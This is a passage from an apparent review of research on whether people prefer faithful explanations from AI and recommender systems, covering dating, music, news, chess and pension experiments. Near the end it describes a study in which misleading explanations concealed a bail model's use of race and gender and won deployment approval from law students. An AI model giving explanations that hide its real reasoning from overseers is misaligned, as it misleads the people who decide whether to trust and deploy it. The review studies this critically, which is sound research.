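Other experiments help to identify when each preference appears:

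- *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults. They preferred one cause to two most strongly when there were two independent effects to explain, as with the aliens. The preference was modest when the two causes worked together to produce one effect, and it reversed under another arrangement of causes.
- Johnson, Valenti and Keil, in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, argue that people take simplicity as a sign that a cause was present to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it would produce all the evidence. Their participants preferred complex explanations when causes produced their effects only some of the time, and liked simple explanations more for physical systems than for social ones.
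- Lim and Oppenheimer found that people generally preferred more complex explanations, and did so more strongly when the event itself was complex.

Part of the conflict may come from how researchers measure simplicity. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo use a definition from *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, which counts only the causes that an explanation leaves unexplained. If a frozen pipe bursts, floods a cellar and ruins a boiler, the story has several steps but only one cause that still needs explaining. It is simple by that measure, but complex if researchers count mechanisms. People could consistently prefer explanations with few unexplained causes and many steps.

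Blom and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bechlivanidis and colleagues in which participants preferred detailed explanations even when the details had nothing to do with causing the event. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that relevance governs people's judgments.

### Relevance to the question and the listener

Miller takes his claim about probability mainly from Hilton and John McClure. Hilton argued in 1996 that the most likely cause is not always the best explanation. Miller reports that McClure found in his 2002 studies that people judge explanations less by probability than by "pragmatic influences", which include usefulness and relevance.

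An earlier paper by Hilton (1991), *A conversational model of causal explanation*, shows that an explanation can seem less relevant without seeming less probable. In its example, a hammer hits a watch and the watch breaks. "Because the hammer hit it" seems a good explanation until people learn that the blow was part of a routine factory test. Most watches survive the test, so a fault in the glass becomes the better explanation. In Hilton's experiment, people who learned about the test rated the hammer explanation as less informative, less relevant and less good, but were about as sure as before that the hammer had broken the watch.

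Precision has a similar effect. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, *New York Times* reporters gradually narrowed down the cause. "Something about the booster rocket" was very likely to be true but too vague to be useful. Each more precise account was more likely to be wrong, yet the reporters kept looking for one. Similarly, Ana's film service could tell her that it recommended film X "because of something in our data", which is certainly true but tells her almost nothing.

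McClure and Hilton also found that people do not always prefer the explanation they think most probable. Miller describes their studies of ordinary actions, such as a man going to a restaurant. People tended to rate "he was hungry and had money" as more probable than "he was hungry", although two facts together cannot be more probable than either one alone. But they preferred hunger alone as the explanation, and wanted the other condition included only when it was unusual.

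Miller cites this kind of error about combined probabilities, known as the conjunction fallacy, as more evidence that probability matters little. But people who commit it are misjudging probability rather than ignoring it. The preference for hunger alone is better evidence, because people chose that explanation even though they thought another was more likely.

People also adapt explanations to whoever is asking. In two experiments reported in *Attribution in conversational context*, Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993) found that speakers explaining an event with several necessary conditions tended to cite the one their listener did not know about. They changed their explanation when they believed the next listener knew different facts. People who usually pay close attention to how they come across did this no more than anyone else, and possibly less. *Telling what they want to know*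 reports that students explaining cases of mass murder fitted their answers to the presumed interests of the researcher, whom the questionnaire identified as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist.

Miller and colleagues cite Slugoski's study as evidence that people judge explanations by usefulness and relevance. However, its participants were giving explanations, so the study shows that speakers try to be relevant but not how listeners would have rated their explanations. Every condition the participants could cite was necessary for the event, so they were choosing among real causes, as Ana's service does when it mentions viewer B and leaves out viewer C.

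*Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) tests usefulness most directly, by examining whether the same explanation seems better when it suits the task at hand. One item in the supplementary materials describes invented microorganisms called glenta, which rise to the ocean's surface during the day. The story supports three true explanations of why a specimen rises: it is a glenta and glentas do this, light-seeking receptors control its movement, and rising helps it replenish its oxygen.

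In the tasks Miller describes, some participants assessed what caused organisms to have certain traits, others sorted organisms into groups, and others said what the traits were for. Across three studies, explanations were rated relatively higher when they supported the conclusions that the task required. For instance, the explanation about receptors was rated relatively higher when people expected to reason about causes. This is good support for Miller, since the explanations stayed the same and only their use changed.

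In their review *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) similarly conclude that people are more satisfied with explanations that seem to support useful learning, although their sense of what will be useful is imperfect. Satisfaction ratings therefore measure perceived rather than actual usefulness.

### Improbable causes and false reports

These studies give Miller's claim considerable support, but they tested which possible cause of an event people prefer, and none tested whether people would accept a false report of how a known process worked. The probability of a cause is different from fidelity to a process. In the invented medical case, a person who diagnoses disease A has a 71% chance of being wrong, but A could still be the true cause. In Ana's case, anyone who can see the calculation knows that genre had no effect, so they could accept "We recommended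 X because it is a thriller" only by accepting a statement they knew to be false.

Some evidence suggests that people would object. Hilton describes a factory worker who sues his employer over his lung cancer and shows that the cancer rate at the factory is nine times the rate in comparable industries. The company's lawyers reply that he smokes heavily and that lung cancer runs in his family. People who heard the reply became less sure that the factory had caused the cancer and rated that explanation as less good. The watch example shows that an explanation can get worse without becoming less credible, but the cancer example suggests that it also gets worse when people begin to doubt it.

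In Hilton's theory, people first look for the cause that is most probably true and then adjust how they present it to suit the question. On this account, they would rule out a reason that played no part before they considered relevance. Lombrozo's final experiment is also encouraging for supporters of fidelity, since most students dropped the simple explanation once the facts were clear.

Film viewers rarely have such facts. Ana cannot see the calculation, so she must rely on the clues people use when uncertain. The thriller sentence does well on most of these clues. It gives one cause, fits what she already believes about films and seems relevant to her choice. The psychological studies therefore give designers reason to expect that viewers will rate this sentence highly, even though it is false. They don't show that viewers would still be content with it after learning how the service works.

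The study by Blom and colleagues, including Miller, comes closer because it deals with an automated system, which applies logical rules to reach conclusions such as whether a ship is fishing illegally. Blom and colleagues wrote software that turns this reasoning into explanations with more or less detail, and showed them to 123 members of the public and five industry experts. Participants preferred fairly complex explanations, but did not want the low-level logical steps. They valued causes that fitted together well, and gave lower ratings to explanations that included common knowledge or unnecessary background. Everything in the explanations came from the system's actual reasoning, so the study shows how much of a true account people want, but did not test how they respond to a false one.

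To close the gap, an experiment would have to vary fidelity while keeping everything else the same. Ana's film service provides a suitable pair of sentences:

- "We recommended X because it is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers."
- "X is a thriller, and you have liked thrillers."

Both sentences give her the same information about the film and herself, and they are almost equally simple. The first also contains a false claim about the algorithm. Half the participants would learn nothing about how the service works. The other half would relabel several films, see that the predictions stayed the same, and answer a few questions to check their understanding. Everyone would then rate one of the sentences. The table gives invented ratings out of seven for two possible outcomes.

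| Sentence | Uninformed participants | Informed participants, if only usefulness matters | Informed participants, if fidelity matters too |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We recommended X because it is a thriller..." | 5.5 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| "X is a thriller..." | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The second sentence is a check. If both ratings fell, participants might just think less of a service that ignores genre. A fall in the first rating alone would show that they object to the false claim itself.

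Ratings depend on the task, so the researchers would also need to give participants different goals. Some would choose a film for the evening, and others would try to stop the service from suggesting thrillers. People in the first group might not mind the false claim, since they learn the film's genre either way. If people in the second group didn't mind it either, even after seeing that genre has no effect, Miller's claim would apply to unfaithful reports as well as improbable causes.

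## Whether users of recommender systems prefer faithful explanations

Several experiments have varied how closely an explanation follows the algorithm behind a recommendation. The most direct comparison comes from online dating. Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018), in *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments*, used one algorithm to recommend partners and two methods to choose the reasons. The less faithful reasons got better ratings.

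### Two ways to explain a match

The researchers built a simulated dating site and recruited single, heterosexual adults aged 18 to 35. Each participant viewed at least 30 realistic profiles and sent pretend messages to at least 10 of them. An algorithm called RECON learned their preferences from these messages. Later, 59 participants came back and received five recommendations each. Each recommendation gave up to three of the recommended person's traits as reasons.

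For 30 participants, a "transparent" method chose traits meant to reflect how RECON made its recommendations. For the other 29, a correlation-based method chose traits that distinguished the people a participant had messaged from those they had viewed but not messaged. Participants then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Transparent reasons | Correlation-based reasons |
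|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the recommended profiles | 3.14 | 3.57 |
| Usefulness of the explanations | 3.00 | 3.77 |
| Perceived transparency | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Perceived competence of the system | 2.62 | 2.88 |

The differences in satisfaction, usefulness and perceived transparency were statistically significant, and the difference in competence was marginal. The researchers found no significant difference in trust or in how relevant participants thought each recommended person was.

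The result for perceived transparency is the most surprising. The questionnaire measured it with the statement "I understand why the system recommended the profiles it did", and people agreed more when the explanations were less faithful to the system. A designer who used this statement to choose the more transparent method would have chosen the less faithful one.

The groups were small, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Based on the published spread of the answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 1.2 points for the difference in usefulness and almost zero to 0.8 points for the difference in satisfaction.

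### Why "never smokes" was a poor reason for Bob

An example from the paper shows how the two methods can disagree. Bob has viewed 25 women's profiles and messaged 10 of the women.

| Trait | Viewed | Messaged | Share messaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never smokes | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| Smokes regularly or occasionally | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Slim | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Average or athletic build | 21 | 6 | 29% |

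RECON recommends Alice, who is slim and never smokes, to Bob. It represents Bob's taste by the number of messages he has sent to women with each trait, and ignores the profiles he viewed without sending a message. The transparent method therefore picks the trait with the higher count. Bob sent six messages to women who never smoke and four to slim women, so the method gives "never smokes" as the reason.

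The correlation-based method measures how strongly each trait goes with receiving a message from Bob. For two yes-or-no properties, the correlation is:

r = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b) × (c + d) × (a + c) × (b + d))

Of the women Bob messaged, *a* had the trait and *b* did not. Of those he passed over, *c* had the trait and *d* did not. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no relationship.

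never smokes: (6 × 3 − 4 × 12) / √(10 × 15 × 18 × 7) = −30 / 137.5 = −0.22

slim: (4 × 15 − 6 × 0) / √(10 × 15 × 4 × 21) = 60 / 112.2 = 0.53

Bob mostly messaged women who never smoke, but only because they made up most of the profiles he saw. He was less likely to message them than smokers. "Never smokes" is therefore faithful to RECON's count but misleading about Bob's taste, while "slim" names a trait he clearly responded to.

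An explanation can be correct about the system and the recommended item but still contradict what the user likes. *Beyond Factual Correctness (2026)* calls this preference inconsistency and treats it as separate from whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

The faithful reason can reveal a weakness in RECON, an advantage that a satisfaction score would not measure. If Bob reads "never smokes" and thinks that he doesn't care about smoking, he has found a real weakness that "slim" would have hidden from him. This would matter to someone trying to correct the system, but the participants were only judging the matches it gave them.

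### How unfaithful were the popular reasons?

The experiment is weaker evidence against fidelity than the ratings suggest, because "slim" is a true reason for recommending Alice. RECON uses body type, and Bob's four messages to slim women count in her favour. If her profile said "athletic", a trait that got only two messages, she would presumably be a weaker match. The correlation-based method chose a real input that meant more to Bob, although it did not have the highest count. This is consistent with Miller's account of selecting relevant causes. The thriller sentence in Ana's case, however, gives a false reason, because her film service does not use genre.

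The transparent reasons were also incomplete, because RECON considers whether the recommended person would like the participant and neither method mentioned this. Since both methods could list three traits, their lists may often have overlapped.

*Supporting Users in Finding Successful Matches in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, a later article by Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and colleagues, tested a plainly unfaithful explanation. The researchers told 25 further participants that users similar to them had shown interest in the recommended person, although RECON does not compare users in this way. These participants rated the matches at 2.36 for relevance, compared with 3.34 for people who received correlation-based reasons. Their satisfaction was 3.28, compared with 4.

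This doesn't show that people objected to the false claim, which they had no way of checking. The explanation also gave them no information about the person they might contact, which alone could explain the low ratings. The comparison is also rough, because the researchers recruited the extra group separately and the satisfaction score for correlation-based reasons was 4, compared with 3.57 in the original test.

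### When a message can cost something

Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus also tested a more complete explanation that covered both halves of RECON's reasoning. It gave reasons why the participant might like the recommended person and why that person might like the participant. Its appeal depended on what was at stake.

Among 59 other participants who simply rated their matches, those who read only about their own interest rated the matches as more relevant than those who read two-sided explanations did, at 3.76 compared with 3.34. In another experiment, 67 new participants played for money, gaining three to four points for a positive reply to a message and losing three for a rejection. Those with two-sided explanations messaged an average of 3.49 of their five matches, compared with 2.83 for the others, and reported more trust in the system.

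The extra half of the explanation covered the chance of a reply, which people need to know when the stakes of rejection are high. This addition made the explanation both more complete and more relevant to the task, so the result does not show that higher stakes made people value completeness for its own sake.

The researchers found a similar pattern on Doovdevan, a real Israeli dating app, where rejection hurts even with no points at stake. In the later article's version of this test, 133 users messaged 54% of the matches they viewed when the reasons came with a statement that the other person was likely to reply, and 42% when the reasons appeared alone.

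The success of the correlation-based reasons did not clearly carry over to the app, where they did no better in later tests than a general message that mentioned no traits. The app's chief executive suggested that this was because people often decide by the picture alone, and because some dislike being told that a trait such as economic level matters most to them. If the second explanation is right, a reason can be unwelcome even when it fits someone's behaviour well.

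### From film displays to song recommendations

Kleinerman and colleagues designed their explanations around a guideline from earlier research that specific features of an item make effective reasons "even if these features are not the actual reason". One source for the guideline is *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* by Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl (2000), an early experiment that compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations. In that experiment, simple displays, such as a chart of ratings or the system's past accuracy, were more persuasive than abstract ones, according to *From latent factors to language* by Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025).

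But Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues point out in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013) that all 21 explanations had low fidelity. Herlocker's team had avoided detailed explanations so as not to overload people. Their experiment could therefore show that simple explanations work, but not that people prefer them to faithful ones.

Kulesza and colleagues tested more faithful explanations with a music recommender. They distinguished between soundness, or how accurately an explanation describes the system, and completeness, or how much of the system it describes. The recommender first found artists through listeners with similar taste, then chose songs by a vote of 100 decision trees that used features such as loudness and tempo. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs and read one of four versions of the explanations.

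| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | A sample of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium / medium | One tree that imitates them | 10 | No |
| High / low | A sample of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Low / high | A rule with a single feature | 15 | Yes |

The soundest and most complete version did best, although the researchers had expected the medium version to strike the best balance. People who read the most complete version had three of the four highest scores for understanding the recommender, and most of them trusted the explanations. The three lowest trust scores came from people who had read the single-feature rules.

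One of these readers complained, "It says loudness again", and could not see why loudness kept appearing. The repetition made the simplification noticeable. Readers might have missed it if the rule had used a different plausible feature for each song.

Other answers support this suspicion. When the researchers asked separately whether the explanations were accurate and whether they included everything important, participants' two scores differed by an average of only 1.5 points on a 21-point scale. Readers of the single-feature rules sensed a problem but could not tell what it was, and even rated the rules as slightly more accurate than complete, when the reverse was true.

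Readers of the single-feature rules trusted the explanations least but were the most positive about whether they were worth the effort. Explanations that were sound but incomplete did badly on this measure and left people with a poor understanding of the recommender. With only four or five people in each group, one unusual participant could change the ranking.

### Faithful and random highlights

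A larger experiment compared faithful explanations with meaningless ones, although it used a detector of offensive Twitter posts, not a recommender. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, analysed answers from 286 people. Participants labelled 15 posts themselves, then saw the same posts again with the detector's labels and could change their minds. Some saw highlights on the four words that had most influenced the detector, some saw highlights on four random words, and some saw no highlights.

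The researchers checked the fidelity of the highlights by deleting all the other words and running the software again. The software gave its original label in at least 97% of cases with the faithful highlights, and in 72% to 77% with the random ones. They repeated the experiment with software at three levels of accuracy. The table gives participants' average reported trust on a five-point scale.

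| Accuracy of the software | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The software's accuracy affected trust more than the explanations did, and no explanation made people trust the software more than they did without one. Fidelity significantly affected reported trust only at medium accuracy, where random highlights lowered it. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people pay more attention to how software behaves when it makes mistakes fairly often.

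Among people using the most accurate software, those who saw faithful highlights reported the same trust as those who saw random ones, but followed the software more often. When it was wrong, they abandoned a correct label of their own in 36% of cases, compared with 17% for random highlights and 6% for none. Each person had only about one chance to do this, so the percentages are uncertain. Still, they suggest that fidelity can influence people who don't report noticing it.

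Randomly highlighted words are both implausible and unfaithful, so the experiment cannot show which quality people disliked. A highlighted insult that the software had ignored would be unfaithful but convincing. Papenmeier and colleagues left that case for future research, and it is the most relevant one to Ana's thriller sentence.

### Two weeks on a news service

Unlike laboratory participants, ordinary users can ignore explanations. The A/B test by ter Hoeve and colleagues ran for 14 days on Blendle, a news service where people can buy single articles. Half the users with personalized selections received reasons that Blendle already used, such as "Because you seem to like a long read every now and then." Article length was not among the ranking algorithm's nine features, so this reason was as unfaithful as the thriller sentence.

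The other users received reasons based on how far an article's position would move if one of its features changed. That test took about 30 seconds per article, so the researchers trained a neural network that could imitate it in a millisecond.

The number of articles people read did not differ significantly between the groups. Users opened the article within two minutes of seeing a reason in 12.1% of cases with the old reasons and 11.6% with the faithful ones. This was good news for Blendle, which wanted to be sure faithful explanations would not put readers off.

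This result is weak evidence that readers were indifferent to fidelity. They looked at only about 3.5 reasons for every 100 articles they read. Many of the old reasons also resembled real features of the algorithm, such as whether a user followed a topic or newspaper. In both groups, a common reason was that the editors had selected the article for everyone. The two sets of explanations therefore differed less in practice than in principle, and nobody asked users which they preferred.

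### Explanations written by language models

Language models have made it easier to compare explanations that read equally well. Manderlier and colleagues asked 326 people to judge film recommendations and their explanations. The recommender represents each person as a mixture of typical viewers, who each have a predicted rating for every film. If Ana were 70% a type that would give film X 4.5 and 30% a type that would give it 3.0, her predicted rating would be 0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 4.05.

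A language model wrote some explanations from these types and weights, and others from films the person had already rated highly. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations based on past films do not faithfully represent how the recommender works. Participants generally responded well to all kinds of explanation, and the statistical differences between them were moderate.

The instructions to the language model blurred the contrast in what otherwise looks like a near-perfect test. For the faithful version, the model was told not to mention the calculation or the weights. For both versions, it was told to write at most two sentences of engaging advice on why the film might appeal. Participants therefore read two justifications based on different information, rather than a true and a false account of the algorithm.

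In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at explanations that contain false information. They used a recommender that reaches each film through a chain of links. For example, it might recommend *Dark Water* to someone who watched *Interstellar* because both are listed as dramas in the data. A language model then wrote 18 kinds of explanation. For some it received the actual chain and the person's viewing history, and for others it received neither.

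Wardatzky and colleagues had 216 people rate a selection of these explanations and 14 language models rate all of them. Neither the people nor the models reliably detected nonfactual content. They therefore advise designers to check the facts in explanations separately instead of relying on ratings.

### Training explanations to improve predictions

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, try to avoid the conflict by making explanations part of the recommender. Their system, RecPIE, recommends places such as cafés and museums. A language model writes one reason why a person might like a place and one why they might not. The recommender uses both texts, along with other data, to predict the person's rating. The language model then receives a reward based on the accuracy of the prediction:

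reward = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

Wang and colleagues use a "usefulness" reward that measures how useful an explanation is to the recommender. If a person rated a place 5, a predicted rating of 4.83 earns 0.85 and one of 4.09 earns 0.52. The explanation may or may not help the person who reads it.

In a user study, 566 participants imagined having visited ten places and read five explanations for a new recommendation. Across three such scenarios, they chose RecPIE's explanation as the most informative 61.5% of the time on average.

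Wang and colleagues also checked fidelity. In one test, they removed places from a person's history and compared the effect of removing a place that the explanation named with the effect of removing one it did not. A ratio of 1 between the two effects means the named places mattered no more than the others. Both this test and the human study included two of the rival systems, PETER and TallRec.

| System | Chosen as most informative | Effect of removing named places relative to others |
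|---|---|---|
| RecPIE | 61.5% | 1.71 |
| PETER | 16.6% | 1.04 |
| TallRec | 2.6% | 1.49 |

RecPIE did best on both measures, which shows that an explanation can be popular and also pass a test of fidelity. But the results for the other two systems show that popularity is a poor guide to fidelity. People chose PETER's explanations about six times as often as TallRec's, although the places PETER named hardly mattered more to its predictions than the places it left out.

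RecPIE's explanations have an unusual claim to fidelity because the recommender uses them to make its predictions. But it turns each text into numbers and combines them with other data, so a sentence might improve a prediction only because it is a proxy for something else, such as the person's age. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be useful for prediction without being faithful, and they describe their tests as conditions a faithful explanation should meet, not as proof of fidelity. Participants also judged someone else's supposed history, so their choices measure how plausible the explanations were, not whether they captured anyone's real motives.

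### Not valuing fidelity, or not seeing it

The experiments show no general preference for either faithful or unfaithful explanations. People responded well to informative reasons about the recommended item or their own taste, and badly to empty, repetitive or nonsensical ones. This fits Miller's view that relevance matters a great deal.

Most of the evidence suggests that participants ignored fidelity because they couldn't see it, rather than because they didn't care about it. The dating-site participants did not know how RECON worked, and Wardatzky's participants often missed false content. In Kulesza's study, people most trusted the version that showed most of the recommender's real workings. Ratings from people who can't see how a system works are weak evidence of what informed users would want.

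The studies are also too small to rule out moderate effects. With about 30 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation, which is large for this research. So although the dating site study found no difference in trust, there could still be a real effect in either direction.

Most participants had little to lose from a bad recommendation, and preferences can shift when the stakes or the outcome change. *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues, 2021) studied explanations of targeted advertisements and loan decisions. People generally disliked being told what would have changed the result, but disliked it less after a refusal. The experiment did not vary fidelity, but it suggests that preferences about explanations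 of film or song recommendations may not carry over to explanations of a rejected loan application.

Finally, most of these results are ratings. The tests on Blendle and Doovdevan recorded behavior, but opening an article or sending a message shows mainly that someone accepted a recommendation, not that it suited them. For example, Bob might message more women after reading "slim" than after reading "never smokes" and still not meet anyone he likes.

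## Whether explanations that people like improve their decisions

In *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney argued that a good explanation lets people judge an item as they will after trying it, and they tested explanations by that standard. A promotional explanation raises only people's initial opinion of the item, so it may persuade someone to buy a book they later regret.

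### Ratings before and after

Bilgic and Mooney tested the idea with a book recommender. Participants rated a recommended book from its explanation alone. They then read about the book on Amazon, as a stand-in for reading the book itself, and rated it again. The measure was the difference:

gap = rating from the explanation − rating after trying the item

A positive gap means that the explanation oversold the book.

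| Type of explanation | What participants saw | Average gap on a five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Words from the book's description that matched their taste | About zero |
| Influence | Books they had rated that most affected the recommendation | About zero |
| Neighbour | A chart of ratings by readers with similar taste | About three-quarters of a point |

Charts of neighbours' ratings had persuaded people best in Herlocker's experiment with film recommendations. In the book study, this kind of chart made people overestimate the books, and their first ratings were almost unrelated to their later ones. First ratings based on keywords predicted the later ratings best.

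Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so an average gap of zero is not enough. In this invented example, Ana rates four films from three different explanations and then watches them.

| Film | From a neighbour chart | From keywords | From a misleading plot summary | After watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Average gap | +0.75 | 0 | 0 | |
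| Average size of error | 1.25 | 0.5 | 2 | |

The average gap for the plot summary is zero, yet the summary leads Ana to the worst film first. Bilgic and Mooney therefore also looked at how much the gaps varied and how closely the two sets of ratings matched.

This result is awkward for supporters of fidelity. Many recommenders use the ratings of similar people, so a chart of those ratings can be a faithful explanation and still be a poor guide to the book. This is probably because the system picks books that similar readers liked, so nearly every recommended book has a favourable chart, and the chart cannot help anyone choose among them.

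The experiment shows that persuasive explanations can be unhelpful. It is weaker evidence about perceived usefulness, because participants rated the books, not the explanations. The second rating was also based on an Amazon page, which is designed to sell the book, so it was only a rough substitute for the opinion of someone who had finished it.

### Reasons without information

A placebic explanation is worded like an explanation but carries no information about the decision. The term goes back to a field experiment by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978), in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*. Experimenters approached 120 adults about to use a photocopier at the City University of New York and asked to go first. Some gave no reason, some a placebic one ("because I have to make copies") and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour was small if the experimenter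 had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Favour | Agreed without a reason | Agreed after a placebic reason | Agreed after a real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the form of a familiar request without thinking about its content, unless agreeing would take some effort. Later writers often cite the experiment as proof that people will accept any reason, but this ignores the results for large favours.

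Even the result for small favours is uncertain. In *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) points out that each of those groups had only 15 or 16 people, so the rise from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people. He calculates a standard error of 14 points for this 33-point difference and considers the data too noisy to support a general claim. He also quotes a partial replication from 1985 by Valerie Folkes, who did not find the same pattern, although she worded some of the requests differently.

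Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested placebic explanations in a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. One group saw no explanations. Another saw placebic ones, such as a note that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". A third group saw explanations that the app used those details to calculate her calorie needs, along with the certainty of each recommendation.

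| Number of participants out of ten who... | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues had ten people per group, so they describe these numbers without testing them for significance. The middle row is still striking, because eight people felt they understood a process they had learned nothing about.

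The experiment can't show whether the placebic explanations led to worse decisions. Salad might have been the right choice for a mother who wanted to lose weight but the wrong one if she disliked it. The app was also a mock-up without a working algorithm, so the "real" explanations were more informative than the placebic ones but no more faithful, since neither kind described an actual calculation.

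Other experiments suggest that the content of explanations matters as well as their form. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people who used an image classifier underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

*My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, tested explanations that were plausible but unfaithful, which Papenmeier and colleagues had left for future research. Participants guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI system. They tended to stick with their own intuition, and fewer of them followed the AI when it gave these explanations than when it gave none. Perhaps this is because the explanations gave specific reasons that participants could dispute, which placebic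 explanations do not.

### Empty explanations and test results

To test whether satisfying explanations help, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, used chess puzzles that could be solved with one of two tactics. One is the fork, in which a single piece attacks two others at once. Online workers practised on up to ten puzzles with advice from a computer, then tried up to five test puzzles alone.

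When someone made a wrong move in practice, the computer recommended the right one. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received what the researchers call an actionable explanation, with information people can reuse, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

The score rewarded speed and accuracy:

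score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

The average test score was 0.129 for actionable explanations and 0.102 for placebic ones. Each puzzle took two correct moves. Someone who found both without a mistake would score 0.129 (1/√60) if they took 30 seconds and 0.102 if they took 48.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a similar experiment about US Social Security, the state pension. Americans can claim it from different ages, and those who wait receive larger monthly payments for fewer years. The 189 participants chose the best claiming ages for invented people with various incomes and lifespans. After each practice case, one group read actionable explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to increase the monthly payments. Participants given a placebic explanation of the same case read only that claiming at 70 would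 pay this person the most in the long run.

| Average result in the test | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Error in pension age, in years (lower is better) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

In both experiments, people did significantly better after actionable explanations than after placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, actionable explanations did not significantly improve chess scores or reduce pension errors, but people who read them in the pension experiment did earn significantly larger bonuses for accuracy.

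None of this showed in the satisfaction ratings. In the chess experiment, the groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the computer, or in how much they thought the computer had explained. In the pension experiment, satisfaction with the computer differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between placebic and actionable explanations.

The chess result calls for some caution because the researchers dropped 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles for being unfinished, very slow or error-filled. If the explanations affected who gave up, dropping those attempts could have distorted the comparison.

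The pension experiment also provides some evidence in favour of ratings. People who thought the practice had prepared them well made smaller errors in the test (correlation −0.39), as did those who thought the explanations had given them insight (−0.32). Only satisfaction with the computer had no clear relation to performance. But participants saw their errors and bonuses during the test and answered the survey afterwards, so they may have based their ratings on their results. Even the stronger correlation accounts for only about 15% of the variation in errors.

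These experiments compare informative explanations with empty ones, not faithful explanations with unfaithful ones. "This forks the king and rook" taught people something, but it is a justification, since it describes the board and not how the software found the move. The pension explanations did reflect the rules of the calculator that produced the answers. Learners needed to know those same rules, so a faithful explanation also taught them what they needed.

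### Trust in a biased model

A convincing but misleading explanation can reverse a person's decision. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) built a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. They designed it to use race and gender, the two factors that law students in an earlier survey most wanted such a model to ignore.

In the main study, 41 law students who knew at least a little about bail decisions each saw either the model's own rules or one of three explanations of the model. The researchers then asked the students whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

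| What the students saw | Agreement with the model's predictions | Students who would deploy it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation that included race and gender | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation without race, gender or the factors students most wanted | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation without race or gender, but with the factors students most wanted | 98.2% | 88% |

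Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference between 9% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. Lakkaraju and Bastani had also warned the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The students' comments confirmed that they mainly looked for race and gender.

These students were answering a practical question about a system that could keep people in jail. Most of those who saw a misleading explanation answered incorrectly by their colleagues' standards. In a survey of perceived usefulness, they would probably have rated that explanation highly, since it contained what they hoped to find.

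The result also shows a weakness in measuring fidelity by how often an explanation's predictions match the model's. All three explanations matched more than 97% of the time, because other details about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Yet two of them did not show that the model used race, which is the reverse of the mistake in Rudin's example. A company that reported only the rate of agreement could call such an explanation highly faithful.

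In a small follow-up with more encouraging results, six other students could ask for different explanations of the same model, including how it treated defendants of different races or genders, and only one of them trusted the model.

### False reasons for false headlines

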